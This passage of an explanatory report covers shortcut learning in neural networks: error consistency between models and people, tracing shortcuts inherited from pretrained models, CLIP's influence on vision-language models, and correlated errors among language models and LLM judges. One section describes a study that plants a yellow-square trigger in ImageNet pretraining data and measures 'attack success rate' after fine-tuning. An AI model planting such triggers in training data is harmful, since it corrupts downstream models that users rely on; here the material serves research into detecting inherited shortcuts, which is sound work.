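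*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that people are more prone to such slips than algorithms, which do not tire. Comparing a model's κ with the human-human ceiling instead of with 1 partly corrects for these slips, because they also lower agreement between people.

Unequal accuracy also limits κ between people. On the 2018 edge drawings, one participant got 96% right and another 61%, so κ between them could not exceed about 0.12 even if both recognised objects in the same way. Firestone similarly argues that a small child would almost certainly do badly on Brain-Score's behavioural tests despite having a human brain.

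### Different rules can produce the same errors

Geirhos and colleagues call consistent errors "a necessary, but not a sufficient condition for similar strategies". They illustrate why consistent errors are not sufficient with two methods of sorting a list. Quicksort picks one entry, puts smaller entries before it and larger ones after it, and then does the same within each part. Mergesort splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Both turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3 and give the same output for any other list of numbers, so comparing outputs can't show which method a program uses. A program that shuffled the list would usually give a different output, which would rule out both methods.

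In this example, "strategy" means the method of calculation. Quicksort and Mergesort implement the same decision rule, so the difference between them doesn't matter for detecting shortcuts. The greater risk is that two different rules agree on every item in the test. For instance, a program that sorts lists of up to ten entries but leaves longer ones unchanged would match Quicksort on any test that contains no list longer than ten entries.

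Errors can also coincide because some items are hard for almost any observer. For example, a test with two possible answers might use photographs that are half clear and half completely dark. Two observers get every clear photograph right, using different cues, and guess independently on the dark ones. Each scores 75%, and they agree on 75% of the items, compared with 62.5% expected from their accuracies. Their κ is 0.33, about the same as between two people on the 2018 conflict images, although they share only an inability to see the dark photographs. Comparing the model only on items of similar difficulty, as *HumanVQA* did by shuffling answers, removes much of this effect.

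*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which a known shortcut produced a high similarity score, though the score compared internal activity instead of errors. Researchers trained a network on photographs with small patches of pixels whose position revealed the category. They then checked whether the same pairs of images produced similar activity in the network and in recordings from a macaque's visual cortex. When they placed the patches closer together for categories that produced similar activity in the macaque, the network scored as high as one trained on ordinary photographs, even though it was classifying by the patches.

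### When the model's rule is better

Geirhos and colleagues say that which rule counts as the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". They note that in medicine, developers may want a model to do better than people. If the aim is to detect disease, the designers may want a rule based on signs that no doctor can see.

Suppose a radiologist reads 80 of 100 chest scans correctly. One model detects faint patterns in the lungs that the radiologist can't see. Another identifies the hospital from a metal token on the scan, like the pneumonia detector described earlier. Each model gets 90 scans right, including 15 of the 20 that the radiologist misread. Both models have a κ of 0.23 with the radiologist, although only the second uses a shortcut. Testing them on scans from a new hospital would help tell them apart, because the second model could no longer use the token to infer how common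 pneumonia is.

### Finding the cue responsible

Even when a low κ comes from a shortcut, it doesn't show which cue the model used. A model that fails on cows on sand may be relying on grass, or it may struggle because the cows in those photographs are small. Bowers and colleagues make the same criticism of benchmarks such as Brain-Score, arguing that the size of the gap between a model and people doesn't show what to change. The Model-vs-Human experiments varied images in specific ways, but Brain-Score averages the results across conditions and so loses the effect of each change.

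Changing the suspected cue gives better evidence. Geirhos and colleagues compared versions of ResNet-50 trained with different amounts of stylised images. On the conflict images, κ with people rose from 0.068 at a shape bias of 21% to 0.098 at 35% and 0.195 at 81%. This supports the idea that reliance on texture caused part of the disagreement. However, some of the rise comes from how the test is scored. Shape answers count as correct on these images, so a network that gives more of them is scored as more accurate, which raises the highest κ it can reach.

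Item-by-item results are still useful for choosing what to test. An evaluator can collect the images that people get right and the model gets wrong, look for a property they share, and edit that property alone.

### Are networks good models of human vision?

Vision scientists disagree about how much can be learned from comparing scores. Bowers and colleagues argue that good predictions don't show that two systems work alike. A digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock, even though their mechanisms are entirely different. They want researchers to run controlled experiments that change one property at a time, and they say neural networks explain almost none of the findings from such experiments in psychology. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) supports their position because, it argues, data are evidence for a claim only if the method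 could have shown that the claim was false.

Wichmann and Geirhos also want models to explain human vision, but they give prediction more weight. In 2023 they considered networks the best predictive models of object recognition so far, but "not yet adequate" as models of human behaviour. One reason was that even the best networks agreed with people only about half as closely as people agreed with each other.

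Wichmann and Geirhos support this verdict with a thought experiment. Researchers could collect one set of images, with tiny adversarial changes or slightly unusual viewpoints, on which people would do well and networks would fail, and a second set of distorted images on which networks would do well and people would fail. Wichmann and Geirhos argue that collecting both sets would be impossible if people and networks recognised images similarly. Firestone's distinction weakens that inference, at least for the distorted images, because people might fail on them only because they have poorer eyesight or too little viewing time.

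Wichmann and Geirhos stressed that their verdict applied only to the networks of the time. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) add in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, a commentary on Bowers and colleagues, that "today's limitations are often tomorrow's successes". Bowers et al. agree in their reply to the commentaries that networks will play an important role in modelling human vision, but they still disagree with many of the commentators about what models are for and how to test whether they resemble people.

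Some models have since agreed with people on silhouettes about as closely as people agree with each other. This removes one of the 2023 objections for that set of images. Silhouettes have no surface texture, so texture can't explain the match. But a model might recognise a cat from the outline of its ears while people use the whole shape. To test this, researchers could keep the ears, change the rest of the outline, and see whether the model and people still give the same answers.

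## How can a shortcut be traced to the model it was inherited from?

How to fix a shortcut in a fine-tuned model depends on where the shortcut came from. Better fine-tuning data should help if the model learned it from that data, but the developer may have to start from a different pretrained model if the shortcut was inherited. A stress test on the fine-tuned model alone can't distinguish these cases, which is why the source of the COVID-19 classifier's errors stayed uncertain even though its pretrained model responded to text printed on the scans.

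### What to compare

The evaluator needs to run the same stress test on four models: pretrained model A, a model made by training A further on new data, a model made by training another pretrained model, B, on the same new data, and a model trained on those data from scratch. Suppose the test adds printed text to X-rays, and the score is the share of a model's correct answers that become wrong. The scores below are hypothetical averages over several training runs.

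| A itself | Built from A | Built from B | From scratch | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 3% | 2% | inherited from A |
| 2% | 30% | 29% | 31% | learned from the new data |
| 40% | 3% | 2% | 2% | present in A, but lost in fine-tuning |
| 40% | 30% | 28% | 2% | probably inherited from A and from B, so B needs testing too |
| 40% | 30% | 29% | 31% | unclear, since the new data alone would be enough |

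Averages matter because training runs differ by chance. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 14 points. With five runs of each model, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages is about 6 points.

If Model A can't do the new task before fine-tuning, evaluators can test it on its original task or train a simple classifier on its internal features. The cue must not predict the answer in the classifier's training data, or the classifier could learn the shortcut from that data.

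### Planting a shortcut

Two pretrained models usually differ in many ways besides the shortcut. Salman and colleagues avoided this problem by making pairs of models that differed only in a planted cue. They trained one ResNet-18 on ordinary ImageNet and another on a version with a yellow square added to some of the dog photographs. The labels stayed the same, so the square became a sign of a dog. They then adapted both networks to other image collections that contained no squares, and measured

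attack success rate = P(C(T(x)) ≠ y | C(x) = y)

Here C is the classifier, y is the correct answer and T(x) is image x with the square added. The formula counts only images that the classifier got right without the square. A square can also cause errors by hiding part of an object, so the evidence for inheritance is the difference between the two networks.

When Salman and colleagues retrained only the last layer, the square caused more errors in the network whose pretraining data contained squares than in the one whose data did not, across a range of new datasets with five runs for each. Fine-tuning every layer reduced the difference but didn't remove it. Other architectures seemed less affected by the planted cue than ResNet-18 under full fine-tuning, so that result may not apply widely.

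Adding the square to more ImageNet photographs made the pretrained network more sensitive to it, but sensitivity after fine-tuning showed no clear trend. The strength of a shortcut in a pretrained model may therefore be a poor predictor of how much of it will carry over to the fine-tuned model.

Salman and colleagues also added squares at random to the new training images, so that the square no longer predicted any class. This removed the shortcut when they fine-tuned every layer, but did not remove it completely when they retrained only the last layer. The result fits the earlier linear example, in which training can correct the weight on a cue only if the cue appears in the training images.

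Balanced data did not work as well for a more natural cue. In one experiment, the pretraining set had 4,000 old men and 1,000 old women, but 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women. A comparison network was pretrained on 2,500 faces from each group. After fine-tuning on a new set, also with 2,500 faces from each group, the first network still relied more on gender when judging age than the comparison network did, even when fine-tuning could change every layer. Gender may be harder to unlearn than a yellow square because it affects many parts of a face.

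These experiments show that inheritance can happen, but the researchers had planted or strengthened the shortcuts. Salman and colleagues therefore looked for shortcuts that ordinary ImageNet models already had. Adding a yellow circle to an image, for instance, made such a model more likely to answer "tennis ball", and adding a chain pattern made it more likely to answer "chain-link fence". They fine-tuned the model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes that include neither object, and added the same patterns to the test images. The fine-tuned model's answers shifted strongly towards particular classes, while those of a model trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch hardly shifted. This result is close to the first row of the table, although pretraining changes much more about a model than its response to circles and chains.

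### Five pretraining runs, a hundred models

D'Amour and colleagues kept the data and architecture fixed and changed only the random seeds. They pretrained BERT five times on the same text and fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times for each task. If reliance on a shortcut depended only on fine-tuning, the five groups of 20 fine-tuned models would differ only by chance.

One task was to score how similar two sentences are. D'Amour and colleagues took short sentences, such as one about somebody walking, and made the subject a woman, a man or a member of some occupation. For each occupation, they calculated

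Δ = s(woman, occupation) − s(man, occupation)

Here s is the model's similarity score for the two versions of the sentence. If the model doesn't link the occupation to either gender, Δ should be about zero. Across occupations, Δ correlated with the share of women in US employment statistics, but the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 among the 100 models. Their scores on the ordinary test ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90.

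D'Amour and colleagues used the F statistic to see how much of this variation came from pretraining. F compares variation between the five groups with variation within them, and is about 1 if the pretraining seed makes no difference. The last column below gives the standard estimate of the share of variance that comes from pretraining, (F − 1)/(F − 1 + 20), where 20 is the number of models per group.

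| Test | F | Share from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gender correlation, sentence similarity | 9.7 | 30% |
| Gender correlation, working out whom a pronoun refers to | 7.9 | 26% |
| HANS (word overlap) | 5.0 | 16% |
| Added negation | 19.6 | 48% |
| Spelling errors | 25.1 | 55% |
| Ordinary MNLI test, same kinds of text as in training | 1.7 | 3% |
| Ordinary MNLI test, other kinds of text | 20.2 | 49% |

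Five pretraining runs are too few to estimate the shares precisely. The effect in the last row is also smaller than it looks, because accuracy on that test varied by less than one percentage point in total. But the differences between the groups must have come through the pretrained weights, because differences in data or design can't explain them.

The five pretrained models also differed before fine-tuning. On StereoSet, which tests whether a language model prefers stereotyped sentences, their overall scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard. To trace a particular stereotype, one would still have to check that the models that showed it most strongly before fine-tuning also did so afterwards.

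Fine-tuning also adds variation. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 image classifiers from a single pretrained model. Their accuracy averaged 86.2% on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but 46.2% on images with severely altered contrast, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. One fine-tuned model is therefore not enough to judge the pretrained model it came from.

### From an image encoder to a vision-language model

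Most open vision-language models join a pretrained image encoder, often CLIP's, to a language model. The encoder also works by itself, so evaluators can test it separately.

To find visible differences that CLIP misses, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched for pairs of images with nearly identical CLIP features (cosine similarity above 0.95) but clearly different features (below 0.6) in DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without text. For each pair, they wrote a question about the difference, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The test has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing would score 25%.

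People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. GPT-4V got 38.7% of the pairs right, and LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP, got 24.7%. These models date from 2023, so the scores are out of date, but the method still applies.

Tong and colleagues sorted the questions into nine types, such as counting and viewpoint, and checked whether each model did badly on the same types as CLIP. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, both of which use a CLIP encoder. These correlations could reflect inheritance, but Bard and Gemini, whose designs were not public, had similar ones of 0.79 and 0.72. Some types of question may be harder for every model. GPT-4V's correlation was only 0.31, but with nine types, a 95% interval for a correlation of 0.71 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, so even the difference between InstructBLIP and GPT-4V could be chance.

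Changing the encoder is a better test. Tong and colleagues trained an earlier version of LLaVA with features from both CLIP and DINOv2, which raised its score from 5.5% to 16.7%. This also doubled the number of image features the language model received, but using larger images to get more features from CLIP alone raised the score only to 6.0%. The source of the features therefore seems to matter more than their number.

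The test favours DINOv2, however, because Tong and colleagues had chosen pairs that DINOv2 could tell apart. They also added features to LLaVA-1.5 from MAE, an encoder they had not used to choose the pairs. The score rose from 24.7% to 27.3%, a gain of only four pairs.

LLaVA may inherit a lack of cue sensitivity here rather than a shortcut. If the encoder barely encodes which way a dog faces, the language model receives little information about direction and may default to the most common answer.

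Gavrikov and colleagues tested for an inherited preference by comparing the shape bias of each of eleven vision-language models with that of its encoder. The difference ranged from −9.5 to +7.4 percentage points and was statistically significant for four models. Eight of the eleven used the same CLIP encoder, and all eight stayed within about four points of that encoder's shape bias. But a model and its encoder can have a similar overall preference and still give different answers to individual images. Error consistency between the models and their encoders ranged from 0.51 to 0.79.

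Prompting is further evidence that the encoder alone doesn't determine which cue a model follows. The encoder produces the same features for an image whatever the question is, yet changing the prompt moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%. Those features must therefore contain information about both shape and texture, and later processing must affect which one the model follows. Gavrikov and colleagues found a smaller effect with images that combined the coarse pattern of one photograph with the fine detail of another. Prompts moved the same model's preference for the coarse pattern between 32.9% and 38.6%.

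The language model may discard one cue almost entirely. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most probable answers included both the shape and texture categories for only 17.7% of images. Stages after the encoder can also lose useful information. *More Accurate, Less Human* found that open vision-language models showed little of the visual grouping present in related encoders.

### What fine-tuning keeps and what it adds

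Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is not enough to trace a shortcut, as a recent medical example shows. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) studied an attention head that attended to annotations on chest X-rays. The head did so on 61.5% of the images before fine-tuning and on 62.5% after the whole network was fine-tuned, including 121 of the 123 images affected at first.

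The head's behaviour clearly persisted, but it is less clear why. The paper suggests that fine-tuning reinforced the behaviour because annotations helped with the new task. In that case, a network without the behaviour might have learned it from the same scans, as in the last row of the hypothetical table. Testing this would require training other networks on those scans. An attention head can also attend to an annotation without much effect on the final answer, so the evaluator would need to measure the answers too.

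Fine-tuning can also introduce a shortcut. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, looked for such shortcuts in the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base

They used singular value decomposition to write ΔW as a sum of simple components ordered by size, then kept only the largest components and added their sum to the original weights. This reduced the accuracy gap between groups by up to a factor of five on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, while lowering accuracy by less than two points. The tests covered three language models and four datasets. Keeping random components or the smallest ones did not have the same effect.

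If removing part of ΔW reduces reliance on a cue, fine-tuning must have contributed to that reliance, but it may have strengthened an association that the original model already had. Testing the original model, which is what remains when all of ΔW is removed, would help show whether the association existed before fine-tuning.

Developers can't count on finding a shortcut in one layer and replacing it. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that no single layer of its vision models was responsible for learning the shortcut or for losing the intended cue. Starting from layers trained on clean data made the final model more robust, because the last layers then had to use the intended cue, but it also raised the error rate on data where the shortcut always worked.

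### When unrelated models make the same mistakes

Companies often don't disclose which model they started from, so outsiders can't make the full comparison. They can still measure error consistency, which requires only the models' answers, but shared errors alone aren't enough to show a shared origin.

Similar errors do not prove that one model inherited a shortcut from another. In the 2020 tests of image classifiers, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 had an error consistency (κ) of 0.793 on edge drawings, although neither started from the other's weights. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks agreed with one another more than people did with one another on all three kinds of altered image tested. All the networks had trained on ImageNet, so they could have learned the same shortcuts separately.

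Suppose two developers each train a network from scratch on the same photographs of cows on grass. On a test of 100 pictures, both networks fail on the ten that show cows on sand and get the rest right. Their κ is 1, although neither inherited anything from the other. Difficult items can also raise κ, even when the training data differ, because blurred photographs and badly worded questions cause errors in almost any model.

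Language models share many errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

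Related models agreed more. On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to agreement, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. But a typical pair with neither in common still agreed about 40% of the time, 27 points above chance. Unrecorded common ancestry could explain some of this agreement, as could overlapping training data or questions with one especially tempting wrong answer.

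Goel and colleagues reduced the influence of ancestry by comparing only models from different developers. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured similarity within each group with CAPA, the version of error consistency that accounts for which answers the models choose. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend, though it could still explain part of the agreement found at every level of accuracy.

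Shared errors matter when developers use several language models as judges to check one another's work. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, estimated that a panel of 32 models was worth only about two independent votes on three language tasks. In the usual formula, k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

votes, so 32 judges are worth two if ρ is about 0.48. But the tasks included questions on which people disagree. If the official answer to such a question is debatable, many judges may count as wrong together because they all prefer another reasonable answer.

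Near-total agreement is harder to explain by shared data or difficulty. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two Llama models, one of which adds vision to a closely related text model, chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87%, although the paper found no public statement of a link between them. Both missed the same roughly 3,100 questions, about 22% of the total, and gave different answers to only about four of them. That is a good reason to ask whether they share a base model.

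In less extreme cases, the evaluator needs to compare the model's error consistency (κ) with its suspected parent against its κ with unrelated models of similar accuracy. If κ is 0.75 with the suspected parent and 0.72 with the unrelated models, the evidence of inheritance is weak. If κ with the unrelated models is 0.40 instead, the evidence is much stronger.

A low κ doesn't rule out inheritance either, because the test images may not contain the cue, such as the yellow square that Salman and colleagues planted.
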